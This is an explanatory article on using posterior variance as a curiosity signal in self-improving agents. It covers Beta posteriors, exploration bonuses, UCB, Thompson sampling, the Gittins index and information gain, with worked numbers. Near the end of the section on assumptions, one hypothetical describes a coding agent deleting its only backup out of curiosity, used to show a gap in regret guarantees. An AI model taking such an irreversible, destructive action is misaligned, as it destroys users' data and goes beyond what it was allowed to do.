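# Curiosity Signals from Posterior Variance in Self-Improving Agents

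## What is a curiosity signal from posterior variance?

A curiosity signal is a number that makes an agent more likely to try something because the attempt should be informative, regardless of what else it achieves. Posterior variance is one way to compute that number. The agent (a program that chooses its own actions, today often built around a language model) records its successes and failures on each task. From this record it computes a probability distribution over its true success rate, called the posterior, and measures how wide the distribution is using its variance. If the distribution is wide, the success rate is still uncertain, and the task gets extra priority or extra reward.

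### The self-improvement loop and its allocation problem

The proposal belongs to work on self-improvement loops, in which an agent repeatedly attempts tasks, has the results checked, and changes its weights, skills, memory or code accordingly. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe such an agent as a foundation model and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Each run yields a signal, such as a test result or a critique, and an update rule then makes a lasting change to the model's weights or the scaffold. Information held only in the model's working context does not count as an update, because it usually disappears when the task ends.

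Each attempt uses computing time, money and the effort of the verifier, which is the test, grader or person that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Suppose an agent has forty kinds of task and can make sixty attempts before its next update. It already has a hundred results on some tasks, two on others and none on the rest. How should the sixty attempts be divided among them? Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, treat this "what to learn" question as one of resource allocation, separate from the question of how to learn, and they also ask who answers it. In STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct reasoning, the designers fixed the order of the problems. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, proposes its next task itself. A posterior-variance rule falls between these two, because people write the formula but the numbers in it come from the agent's own record.

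Even careful testing often produces sparse and uneven records. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as having about 300 problems across 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

### From a record to a posterior

The simplest model assumes that every attempt at a task succeeds with the same unknown probability θ, independently of the other attempts. The agent starts with a prior, a distribution over θ that expresses its assumptions before the first attempt. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the results so far to give the posterior, an updated distribution over θ.

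When each result is either a success or a failure, the Beta distribution makes the posterior easy to compute. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives the standard update for its two parameters. The agent starts from Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second, so after s successes and f failures the posterior is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). Statisticians call this the Beta-Bernoulli model.

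Let n = s + f + 2, the number of attempts plus two imaginary ones that the prior contributes. The posterior mean is m = (1 + s)/n, a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century, and the posterior variance is

m(1 − m)/(n + 1).

The denominator grows with every attempt. The numerator depends on the results, and it peaks when successes and failures balance.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the same posterior for small language-model tests, where the usual error bar is unreliable. The usual error bar uses only the observed success rate, so a model that fails ten questions out of ten gets a bar of zero width. The Beta posterior for the same record has a standard deviation of 0.077. In their simulations, the Beta intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, but the usual intervals did so too rarely. At 100 questions, the usual nominal 95% intervals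 contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The main simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which somewhat favors that method.

The prior can also make the estimate worse. In *Bayesian-Agent*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps a Beta record for each reusable skill of a language-model agent. They worked out when the posterior mean has a lower squared error than the raw success rate. With a uniform prior and ten trials, the posterior mean has the lower error when the true rate is between about 0.14 and 0.86. The raw rate is the better estimate on tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

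### Ignorance and noise

Two sorts of uncertainty bear on the next attempt. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, which more data cannot reduce. In the Beta-Bernoulli model they add up exactly, by the law of total variance, a decomposition that *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts for classifiers in general. The variance of the next result equals the average of θ(1 − θ) over the posterior, which is the aleatoric part, plus the variance of θ itself, which is the epistemic part. Here are four records worked through:

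| Record | Posterior | Mean | Posterior variance (epistemic) | Average outcome variance (aleatoric) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| untried | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 1 of 2 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 8 of 10 | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | 0.014 | 0.173 |
| 50 of 100 | Beta(51, 51) | 0.50 | 0.0024 | 0.248 |

The untried task, the task with one success in two attempts and the task with fifty in a hundred all have the same best forecast for the next attempt, an even chance with a total variance of 0.25. Ignorance of the success rate accounts for a third of that variance on the untried task and less than a hundredth on the task with a hundred attempts. That last task has the most random outcomes in the table but also the narrowest posterior. An agent that sought unpredictable results would keep returning to it and learn nothing, which is known as the noisy-TV problem, after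 a television that shows only static. Following posterior variance avoids this problem because the agent favors tasks whose success rates are still uncertain.

The two spreads are easy to confuse. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns of the same confusion in a related method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one value per option from its posterior and takes the option with the best draw. The draw comes from the distribution over the success rate, not the distribution of a single result. In *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012) point out that the variance used in their bonus tends towards zero with experience, however random the world is.

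The line between ignorance and noise depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model can reveal structure in what looked like irreducible noise. For example, the record of 50 successes in 100 attempts might pool two kinds of file-conversion job, one that the agent always completes and one that it never does. The Beta-Bernoulli model treats the mixture as a coin toss and gives it almost no priority, even though the outcomes would not be random under a model that tracked file type.

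*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of ordinary data removes an uncertainty that a single observation of a different kind would resolve. The same problem could plausibly arise in a self-improvement loop whose verifier checks only the format of an answer. A thousand more attempts would narrow the posterior over passing the check but give no information about whether the answers are right, which a person might be able to judge from one careful reading.

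### Why a narrow posterior can still mean little evidence

Posterior variance depends on the mix of successes and failures as well as the number of attempts, because its numerator, m(1 − m), shrinks as the record becomes lopsided. A record of 0 successes in 10 attempts gives Beta(1, 11), with a variance of 0.0059, less than half the 0.014 of the task with 8 successes in 10. A task on which the agent succeeds three times in four would need about 29 attempts to reach 0.0059. A task can even rank as more uncertain than one with half as many attempts. Three successes in six attempts give a variance of 0.028, while three failures in three give 0.027.

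This is correct as a statement about θ. With a uniform prior, the chance that the true rate exceeds 0.24 after ten straight failures is one in twenty. But a self-improving agent may need to answer a different question, such as whether a different method could solve the task, and ten failures with the old method are little evidence about that. Ranking by variance gives a low rank to tasks the agent consistently fails, including some of the tasks where improvement would matter most.

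More evidence narrows a posterior on average, but a single surprising result can widen it. For example, if the eleventh attempt succeeds, the variance rises from 0.0059 to 0.0093.

Another difficulty is that the model assumes a fixed success rate θ, while the loop is meant to change it. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025), which comes closest to the proposal in its pure form, gradually discounts old evidence. Its language-model agent holds a Beta belief about each of many propositions and seeks outside feedback where the variance of that belief is greatest. At each update, the agent multiplies both parameters by a forgetting factor γ, slightly below 1, before adding the new result. The sum of the parameters then settles at 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. The variance of an evenly balanced belief therefore cannot fall below about 0.0025, so the agent never stops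 seeking feedback.

Chong and colleagues state that this floor holds only if supporting and contradicting evidence both keep arriving. Applied to a task that the agent always fails, the fading shrinks the success parameter, including its prior, towards zero, and the variance goes to zero with it. Forgetting therefore makes the problem with 0 of 10 worse. Chong and colleagues tested the variance rule in simulations, where it beat random choice when some propositions came up far more often than others.

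### From variance to a choice

An agent that only ever went where it knew least would never use what it had learned. This is the explore-exploit trade-off: the agent wants high reward now, and it must give some of that up to discover better options for later. The simplest rule scores each option as

estimated value + κ × posterior standard deviation,

where κ is a constant that the designer picks, and the agent takes the option with the highest score. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the estimate. *From Brittle to Robust* (2026) describes how the balance shifts by itself: early on the uncertainty term dominates, and as data accumulate the score converges to the estimate alone.

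The ranking of the tasks depends on κ. If the posterior mean is used as the estimated value and κ = 1, the task with 8 successes in 10 attempts scores 0.87 and ranks above the untried task, which scores 0.79. With κ = 2, the untried task ranks first, scoring 1.08 to the other's 0.99. The order switches at a κ of about 1.5. The task with 0 successes in 10 attempts ranks last in both cases.

Such rules come from bandit problems, where an option's value is the reward from choosing it. An agent choosing a task to practise may have reason to avoid one it already does well, so the designer has to replace the rule's first term, perhaps with an estimate of how much practice would help, or drop it. Chong and colleagues deliberately drop it, which makes sense when performance during practice isn't scored. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, note the corresponding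 variants of the bandit problem, which test the player only after a learning period has ended.

Whether any of this counts as curiosity is disputed. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word for agents that predict how their environment responds to their actions, improve that prediction from current interaction, choose actions by how much they expect them to improve it, and keep the improvement beyond the model's context window. They argue that today's language-model agents mostly sample varied outputs from a fixed model. A stored Beta record of verified outcomes, updated after each attempt and used to pick the next, arguably meets these four conditions in a minimal form. As long as people supply the task list, it would not meet their further condition for open-ended curiosity, that the agent itself decides what is worth predicting.

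### Three uses of the same number

The signal can be part of the reward that the agent learns or plans to maximise. Sorg and colleagues add a multiple of the posterior standard deviation to the average reward of each action in each situation, and they prove limits on how long the resulting agent can act badly. Because the agent plans ahead using this sum, it will go through familiar situations to reach uncertain ones.

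When the signal serves as a **priority for choosing tasks**, it decides only what the agent attempts next, and the attempt is scored as usual. *Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* selects practice goals this way, using a measure related to posterior variance. It trains several value estimators and favours goals on which their predictions disagree. A system can also keep a posterior without using its variance as a signal, as Wu and colleagues' system does. It marks a skill with an empty record for exploration, but otherwise decides whether to patch, split or retire a skill based on counts and estimated success, not the width of the posterior.

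**A flag for human testers.** The signal can also show outside testers where evidence about the agent is thin. The closest worked examples automate the testing as well as the choice of what to test. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) considers a model with too many capabilities to test, each of which may take hundreds of questions to score. One of its two selection rules picks the capability with the largest posterior variance to test next. The paper uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which related capabilities share evidence, so a score on linear equations also narrows the estimate for factoring. If the Gaussian process's settings are held fixed, its variance depends on which capabilities have been tested and not on their scores, so a run of failures doesn't lower a capability's priority, as it would under the Beta model.

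*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) instead estimates one overall score, and selects the question whose answer should most reduce the posterior variance of that score. A question with a very uncertain answer can rank low if the answer would provide little information about the overall score.

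## Why should an agent be rewarded for going where it is uncertain?

Suppose an agent has two attempts left and two tasks to choose from. The first task always gives 0.52 points per attempt. The second gives one point for a success and nothing for a failure. The agent has never tried the second task, so under the uniform prior it estimates a 0.5 chance of success. An agent that looks only at the next attempt chooses the first task twice and collects 1.04 points. An agent that plans ahead tries the second task first. If it succeeds, its estimated success rate rises to 2/3 and it stays with that task. If it fails, it switches to the first task. On average this plan earns 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.52, or about 1.09 points.

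The unknown task is worth trying because the agent can keep doing it if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't. That advantage depends on how much time remains, so with only one attempt left, the agent should take the certain 0.52.

### Planning over future beliefs

A Bayes-optimal agent applies this reasoning to its whole future. Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. The Bayes-optimal agent treats its own belief about these quantities as part of the state. Sorg and colleagues write the value of taking action a in state s with belief b as

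Q(s, b, a) = R_b(s, a) + γ Σ P_b(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. R_b and P_b are the reward and the transition probabilities that the agent expects under its current belief, γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and b′ is the belief after the agent has seen the next state.

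Information has value in the equation only because a better belief b′ leads to better choices later, and the equation contains no curiosity bonus. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) separates the value of the information an agent has collected from the value of its current situation. The noisy TV offers no valuable information, so a Bayes-optimal agent would have no reason to watch it.

The simplest bandit problems, with independent options and no changing state, can be solved exactly using the Gittins index. An option's index is the certain payment per round that would be worth as much as having the option available. *Gittens Index* (2019) reprints values from Gittins's 1979 paper for a discount factor of 0.75. An untried option has an index of 0.621. After one success and one failure the index is 0.576, and after two of each it is 0.555. The posterior mean is 0.5 in all three cases, so the premium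 for uncertainty falls from 0.121 to 0.076 to 0.055. Each premium is about one and a half times the posterior variance. This gives some support for a variance bonus, but the comparison covers only three cases and one discount factor.

An agent that explores only when it expects exploring to increase its discounted reward can stay wrong permanently. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) recalls a 1974 result that a policy maximizing discounted reward eventually settles on a single option, and that with some probability this option is not the best one. The policy still maximizes discounted reward, because the discounted gain from exploring further would not make up for the reward lost while exploring.

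Outside such special cases, the computation is intractable because every possible result leads to a different belief, and the agent has to plan for each. In an example in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the number of state-belief combinations grows as 4 to the power of the planning depth, so looking twenty steps ahead involves about a trillion of them. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) reduces the computation by simulating futures in worlds drawn from the agent's belief, but it reaches the Bayes-optimal policy only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

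### Bonuses that stand in for foresight

An agent needs much less computation if it plans with its current average beliefs as if they were final. It still updates those beliefs after each result, but its plans never account for what it will learn. With the two tasks above, it would take the certain 0.52 every time, because it values an attempt at the unknown task at 0.5 and adds nothing for the information gained. A curiosity bonus compensates for this omission. The designer adds reward to actions the agent has little evidence about, and the agent then plans as it would in a known world.

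In *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, Strehl and Littman (2008) present model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB), which adds a bonus of β/√n to an action's estimated value in a given state. Here n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state, and β is a constant. The square root comes from sampling error, since the average of n independent results typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If β is large enough, the estimated value plus the bonus is very likely to be at least the true value.

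This deliberate overestimate is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. An optimistic agent chooses an action either because the action is good or because the agent doesn't know enough about it. In the second case, trying the action supplies the missing evidence, and after a limited number of tries the bonus becomes negligible. Strehl and Littman prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the best policy for the true environment on all but a limited number of steps, and that this number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the required accuracy. Such guarantees are called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

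Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, use a smaller bonus, β/(1 + n), where n includes the prior's imaginary trials. They compare their agent with the Bayes-optimal agent rather than with the best policy for the true environment. One more observation can change the predicted probabilities of the next states by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, so the possible benefit of learning more shrinks at the same rate. Their agent performs within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but a polynomial number of steps.

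With β = 1 and no imaginary trials, the two bonuses are:

| Trials | MBIE-EB, 1/√n | Kolter and Ng, 1/(1 + n) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.091 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.0099 | 10.1 |

Both 1/√n and 1/n are related to the posterior-variance signal, but they depend only on the number of attempts, n. If the proportions of different results stay fixed, 1/√n shrinks at about the same rate as the posterior standard deviation, and 1/n at about the same rate as the variance.

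The smaller bonus can leave the agent stuck on a worse option. Kolter and Ng prove that no algorithm whose bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n can be PAC-MDP. In their example, one option succeeds with probability 0.75 and another gives a known reward slightly below 0.75. After an unlucky run, the estimate for the better option plus its bonus falls below the known reward. The agent then switches to the known option, where it learns nothing more about the better one, and never returns. For any such bonus, they construct a case where this happens with probability at least 0.15. However, the loss per step in the example is small.

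These guarantees describe how the number of bad steps grows, but they are of little use for setting a step budget. Kolter and Ng tested their method on a chain with five states and two actions, planning six steps ahead. For ε = 0.1, their formula gives a limit of about 47 million bad steps on this chain, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Their formula for standard PAC-MDP methods gives about 2.3 billion. Their theorem also requires β = 72, but the best value they found in practice was 2.5. With that setting, the 1/n agent outperformed MBIE-EB, though they caution that the test is too small to be a rigorous evaluation.

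### The bonus of Sorg, Singh and Lewis

A count treats every attempt as equally informative, and an attempt at one task leaves the counts for all others unchanged. Sorg and colleagues replace the count with the width of the posterior itself, so theirs is a variance bonus in the strict sense. For each state and action the bonus is

β_R σ_R + β_P √(Σ σ_P²),

where σ_R is the posterior standard deviation of the expected reward, σ_P is the posterior standard deviation of the probability of reaching a particular next state, and the sum runs over next states. The designer chooses the two constants.

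The justification is Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity with finite variance falls far from its mean. The chance of a deviation of at least η is at most σ²/η², so if the agent sets η to σ/√ρ, the chance is at most ρ. With ρ = 0.04, for example, the true value lies within five standard deviations of the mean at least 96% of the time. For a task with 50 successes in 100 attempts, that puts the true success rate within 0.25 of the estimate. This bound is very cautious, since the Beta posterior itself gives a margin of about 0.10 at the same probability, but it holds for a posterior of any shape.

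Sorg and colleagues set the bonus large enough to cover these possible errors. The transition part of the bonus has an additional weight of γS/(1 − γ), where S is the number of states, because a mistake about where an action leads affects all the rewards that follow. With A actions, the planned values are at least as high as the true optimal values throughout learning with probability at least 1 − 2S²A²ρ, so the agent is optimistic in the same sense as MBIE-EB.

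Their main theorem concerns a slightly simplified agent that makes a new plan only when it has tried some action in some state often enough to consider it known. Let C(s, a) be the number of trials needed to bring the bonus for action a in state s below a small threshold. With a probability of at least 1 − 4δ, the agent's policy is within 4ε of optimal for the true environment on all but

O( [Σ C(s, a) / (ε(1 − γ)²)] ln(1/δ) ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) )

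steps. The prior enters through C. If the posterior narrows quickly, the agent makes fewer mistakes. The proof assumes that trying one action never increases the number of trials that another needs.

With an uninformative prior, the bonus offers little beyond MBIE-EB. The usual choice is an independent Dirichlet prior for each state and action, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. If n includes the prior's imaginary trials, the square-root term is at most 1/√(n + 1), which is nearly the MBIE-EB bonus. The term can be smaller when one outcome is much more likely than the others. With n = 10 and two next states whose estimated probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the term is 0.13 and the upper bound is 0.30.

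The gain over a count bonus comes from structured priors. If the agent knows that every action always has the same effect, a single trial of an action reveals its effect, and C is at most 1, but a count bonus would keep rewarding the agent for repeating the action. If the prior links different parts of the environment, an observation in one place can also remove uncertainty in another. This matters for an agent with many related skills, since a successful database query may be good evidence about a similar query it has never tried.

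### Chain and Hunt the Wumpus

Sorg and colleagues tested both predictions. In the chain environment, one action moves the agent forward through five states and gives 1 point at the far end. The other returns it to the start and gives 0.2 points. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and its action has the other action's effect. The best policy is to always choose the forward action, which averages 3,677 points over 1,000 steps.

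Hunt the Wumpus takes place in a cave with 4 × 4 locations. A monster, the wumpus, sits in one of them, and each location has a prior probability of 0.2 of containing a deadly pit. The agent smells a stench next to the wumpus and feels a breeze next to a pit, but it cannot sense the direction of either. It has one arrow. The agent earns 1 point for killing the wumpus and 0 for missing or dying, and it loses 0.01 points for every other step. It gets one life per cave, so it has to reason from the prior about which locations are safe. The researchers gave every agent the true prior and tuned the size of each bonus.

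| Method | Chain, Dirichlet prior (points in 1,000 steps) | Wumpus (points per episode) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance bonus | 3,465 | 0.508 |
| 1/√n bonus | 3,462 | 0.291 |
| 1/n bonus | 3,430 | 0.293 |
| No bonus | 3,078 | 0.266 |
| BOSS | 3,003 | 0.183 |

The figures are averages over 500 runs. On the chain, where the standard errors were between 20 and 50 points, the three bonuses performed about equally well and clearly beat planning without one. Kolter and Ng had found that 1/n did better than 1/√n on a similar chain, but that advantage did not appear here. When Sorg and colleagues told the agents that the whole chain had a single unknown slip probability, the problem became so easy that the agent without a bonus scored 3,642, about the same as the others.

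In the cave, the agent collected about 70% more reward with the variance bonus than with either count bonus. The best setting for the count bonuses was 0.012, barely above the penalty for a step, so these bonuses hardly changed the agent's behavior. With larger settings, the 1/√n agent spent most of its time on safe actions such as turning in circles, which had low counts but revealed nothing. The posterior variance of a turn is zero because the agent already knows what turning does.

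BOSS failed in a different way. It draws several possible worlds from the posterior and lets the agent plan as if it could choose among them, so the agent chose one with the wumpus straight ahead and fired on the first step. The variance agent wasn't optimal either, since it sometimes kept locating pits after it had found the wumpus.

This is strong evidence that a variance bonus can use a good prior. It doesn't show how the bonus would perform with a bad one, because every agent's prior was the distribution the researchers sampled the caves from.

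### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

When each choice leaves the agent in the same situation, it can use uncertainty without planning through a sequence of states. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule computes a range of plausible values for each option and chooses the option whose range reaches highest. Strehl and Littman justify this choice by explaining that if the chosen range is wide, trying the option is informative, and if it is narrow, the option must be close to the best, provided all the ranges contain their true values. The rule from the previous section, estimated value plus κ posterior standard deviations, is a Bayesian version, but many UCB methods calculate the range from counts without forming a posterior. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) shows a close mathematical link between Bayesian upper confidence bounds and the Gittins index,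 so this simple rule is closer to optimal planning than it appears.

Thompson sampling adds no bonus, because its random draws from the posterior already make the agent explore. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also calls the method probability matching, because it chooses each option with the probability that the option is the best. Suppose the agent must choose between a task with 8 successes in 10 attempts and one it has never tried. It picks the untried task a quarter of the time. If the untried task is replaced by one with 50 successes in 100 attempts, the estimated success rate is still 0.5, but the agent picks it only about 4% of the time because its posterior is narrower.

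Under Thompson sampling, a wide posterior matters only if it leaves some chance that the option is best. When the alternative is a task with a known success rate of 0.98, Thompson sampling tries an untried task once in fifty choices. UCB with κ = 2 would try it immediately, because the untried task scores 1.08. Thompson sampling is therefore better suited to an agent meant to maximize reward than to one meant to map its own abilities.

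Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for assigning patients to medical treatments. Researchers largely ignored it until about 2010, when experiments showed that it often matched or beat UCB. Theoretical work followed, mostly on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option. Qu and colleagues show that, under a mild condition on the rewards, the expected regret of Thompson sampling with two options grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

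They also show what the method implicitly optimizes. Let M be the expected value of the better option and x the expected reward of the next choice. Thompson sampling minimizes

(M − x)² + νx,

where ν is the covariance between the difference in the two options' values and the sign of that difference. If the agent is sure which option is better, ν is zero and the agent simply takes it. Doubt about the ranking raises ν and pulls the agent away from the current favorite.

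Neither UCB nor Thompson sampling is the best possible rule. Qu and colleagues computed a policy that plans ahead to minimize the sum of squared regrets, and in their simulations it had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) reports experiments in which a version of the Gittins strategy improved on both UCB and Thompson sampling.

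### How much curiosity is enough?

All of the bonuses above have a coefficient, and the theory usually recommends one that is far too large. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, look for a minimum instead. They study active inference, a framework in which an agent weighs expected information against expected cost. At each step their agent chooses the query that maximizes

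β × (expected information gain) − (expected cost).

The signal is expected information gain, which is related to posterior variance. They call curiosity sufficient if β is large enough that, for at least one available query, the value of the information is at least the expected cost.

Li and colleagues prove two results from this condition. The first, about learning, assumes a discrete set of hypotheses that includes the true one, a prior with finite entropy H₀, and queries whose expected costs under the wrong hypotheses exceed the cost under the true one by at least A on average. The posterior probability of the wrong hypotheses then falls below ε within βH₀/(Aε) steps, where β is the largest coefficient used. Doubling the coefficient doubles this bound, so curiosity beyond the minimum weakens the guarantee. The theorem is stated for the final step, but the proof limits only the average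 over all steps, which ensures that the probability is that low at some step.

The second result gives an upper limit on the total regret when a Gaussian process models an unknown function. It assumes that regret changes smoothly with the outcome and that the agent's estimate of the cost is never off by more than a known amount. The limit grows with the number of steps, although the paper calls the regret "bounded". The average regret approaches zero only if the available information grows slowly enough and the errors in the cost estimate also approach zero. Each query yields less information as the agent learns, so the minimum β can rise over time unless the expected cost also falls.

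Their synthetic tests match the theory in a simple setting. The first has six possible hidden states and four actions, only one of which is informative, and compares curiosity coefficients of 2.0, 0.8 and 0.05. Learning required sufficient curiosity, and it stalled when the cost differences no longer favored the true state. In the second, the agent searches for the maximum of a known curve on 200 points, with coefficients between 0.3 and 6. Once curiosity was sufficient, smaller coefficients gave lower regret, while a lasting error in the cost estimate increased regret. Each result averages only five random seeds. In the search test, the researchers computed the agent's cost estimate from the true maximum, which a real agent would not know.

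### Assumptions that a self-improving agent breaks

Like the Beta model, all these results assume a fixed environment. In the bandit model of Qu and colleagues, the success rates are drawn once, before the first round, and never change. In the proof for MBIE-EB, the agent even ignores all data on an action after trying it a set number of times. Suppose an agent in a self-improvement loop fails a task ten times, receives an update that raises its true success rate to 0.8, and then succeeds in eight of the next ten attempts. Its Beta posterior has a mean of 0.41, about half the true rate, and the bonus has shrunk as if all twenty attempts were evidence about the current agent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees can weaken when the environment changes or the model is wrong.

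The Bayesian results also depend on the prior. The theorem of Sorg and colleagues applies to an environment drawn from the agent's own prior, and nobody has such a distribution for a language-model agent's tasks. When Kolter and Ng gave their agent a strong but wrong prior, it performed worse because the prior's imaginary trials reduced the bonus while the agent's model was still poor. Similarly, if a structured prior wrongly links two skills, success at one will remove the agent's curiosity about the other.

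Finally, the MDP guarantees do not account for mistakes that cannot be undone. They limit the number of bad steps but not the damage from any one of them, and they compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. Strehl and Littman discuss an extreme case in which the first action leads irreversibly to either a region with large rewards or one with small rewards. An agent that chooses the wrong region can still count as near-optimal afterwards if it earns close to the most reward available there. By the same measure, a coding agent that deleted its only backup out of curiosity would not be penalized for the loss on later steps, provided that it then acted as well as it could without the backup.

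## How do posterior variance, information gain and learning progress differ?

Posterior variance measures how uncertain an agent is about its success rate on a task. Separate measures exist for how much the next attempt will teach the agent, whether practice is making it better, and whether knowing the success rate matters to any decision. An agent may choose different tasks depending on which measure it follows.

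| Measure | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Posterior variance | How uncertain is the agent now? |
| Expected information gain | How much should the next result reduce that uncertainty? |
| Bayesian surprise | How far did the last result move the agent's belief? |
| Learning progress | How fast is the agent improving? |
| Value of information | How much better would the agent's decisions be if it knew the result? |

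### Expected information gain

Expected information gain is how much an observation should reduce posterior entropy, on average. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, in nats when the formula uses natural logarithms.

Suppose an agent's belief about its average score on a task is a normal distribution with variance v, and each observed score carries noise with variance w. One observation reduces the variance of the belief from v to vw/(v + w), and the information gain is

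½ ln(1 + v/w).

Suppose two tasks both start with posterior variance v = 1. The first has a precise grader (w = 0.1), and one attempt yields 1.20 nats of information. The second has an erratic grader (w = 10), and one attempt yields 0.048 nats. The agent would need 100 attempts at the second task to learn as much as it learns from one attempt at the first.

If the noise is the same on every task, this formula and posterior variance rank the tasks identically. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to relate information gain to the upper confidence bound for Gaussian processes. The paper calls the match approximate because the upper confidence bound uses the standard deviation, not the variance.

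In the Beta model, the noise depends on the success rate, so the measures differ. Let V be the posterior variance and n the number of attempts plus the prior's two imaginary ones. The posterior mean would be 1/(n + 1) higher after a success than after a failure. By the law of total variance, the expected reduction in variance equals the variance of the new mean, which is V/(n + 1). The table gives this reduction and the information gain for the four records from the first section and for the task with ten straight failures.

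| Record | Posterior variance | Expected reduction in variance | Expected information gain (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| untried | 0.083 | 0.028 | 0.193 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.014 | 0.0011 | 0.039 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.0059 | 0.00045 | 0.035 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.0024 | 0.00002 | 0.0049 |

The untried task has 34 times the variance of the task with a hundred attempts and about 1,200 times the expected reduction in variance, but only about 40 times the information gain. Information gain in this model is close to 1/(2(n + 1)), so it depends almost entirely on the number of attempts. Ranking by information gain gives the task with ten failures nearly the same priority as the task with eight successes in ten, whereas ranking by variance gives it less than half as much. Information gain also reverses an odd ranking from the first section, where three successes in six attempts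 counted as more uncertain than three failures in three. The task with three attempts now comes first, with an information gain of 0.084 nats compared with 0.059 for the task with six.

These differences persist over many attempts. Suppose an agent divides its attempts between a task with a true success rate of 0.5 and one with a rate of 0.9. If it always picks the task with the larger variance, about 74% of its attempts eventually go to the first task. That share is 62% if it picks the larger expected reduction in variance, and half if it picks the larger information gain. The expected reduction suits a designer who wants the smallest total squared error across all the estimates. Although it ranks tasks steeply, it divides attempts more evenly than variance does because the priority it gives a task falls faster with each attempt.

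When tasks share evidence, an attempt at one can narrow the posterior for another. Lopes and Montesano therefore distinguish uncertainty sampling, which queries the most uncertain point, from variance reduction, which queries the point that most reduces the variance of predictions elsewhere. Variance reduction can require a lot of computation, since the agent may have to work out the effect of each query on many other points.

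### Bayesian surprise

An agent computes expected information gain before an attempt. After the attempt, it can measure how far its belief actually moved. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who studied what attracts people's gaze, called this shift Bayesian surprise and defined it as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new belief and the old one, a measure of how much two distributions differ. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) explains that expected information gain is the average of this shift over the possible results. After each step, the agent in *VIME* receives a multiple of the approximate shift as extra reward.

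After ten straight failures, the expected information gain from an eleventh attempt at the task is 0.035 nats. Another failure would move the belief by only 0.004 nats, while a success would move it by 0.38. Because the success would also widen the posterior, a reward for reducing variance would penalize the agent for the more informative result. A reward based on Bayesian surprise would not, because Bayesian surprise is never negative.

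Information gain also differs from surprise in the everyday sense of an unpredicted result. On the task with 50 successes in 100 attempts, the agent can't predict the next result at all, but either result moves its belief by only 0.005 nats.

In *Quantifying Curiosity*, Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo tested which of several such quantities human curiosity follows. Participants watched 50 digs at two mines, and each dig produced gold or rocks. They knew that on 30% of digs a bandit stole the gold and left rocks. After each dig, they rated how curious they were about whether the bandit had intervened. For each dig, the researchers used a Bayesian model to compute the uncertainty about the mine's rate of producing gold and how much information about that rate participants would gain by learning whether the bandit had intervened.

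Among 101 people in the first experiment, uncertainty about the mine explained 3% of the variance in curiosity and expected information gain explained 31%. In the second, with 99 people, the figures were 2% and 22%. The two measures differ clearly when a dig produces gold. Participants then know that the bandit did not intervene, so they would learn nothing from the answer, however uncertain they are about the mine's rate.

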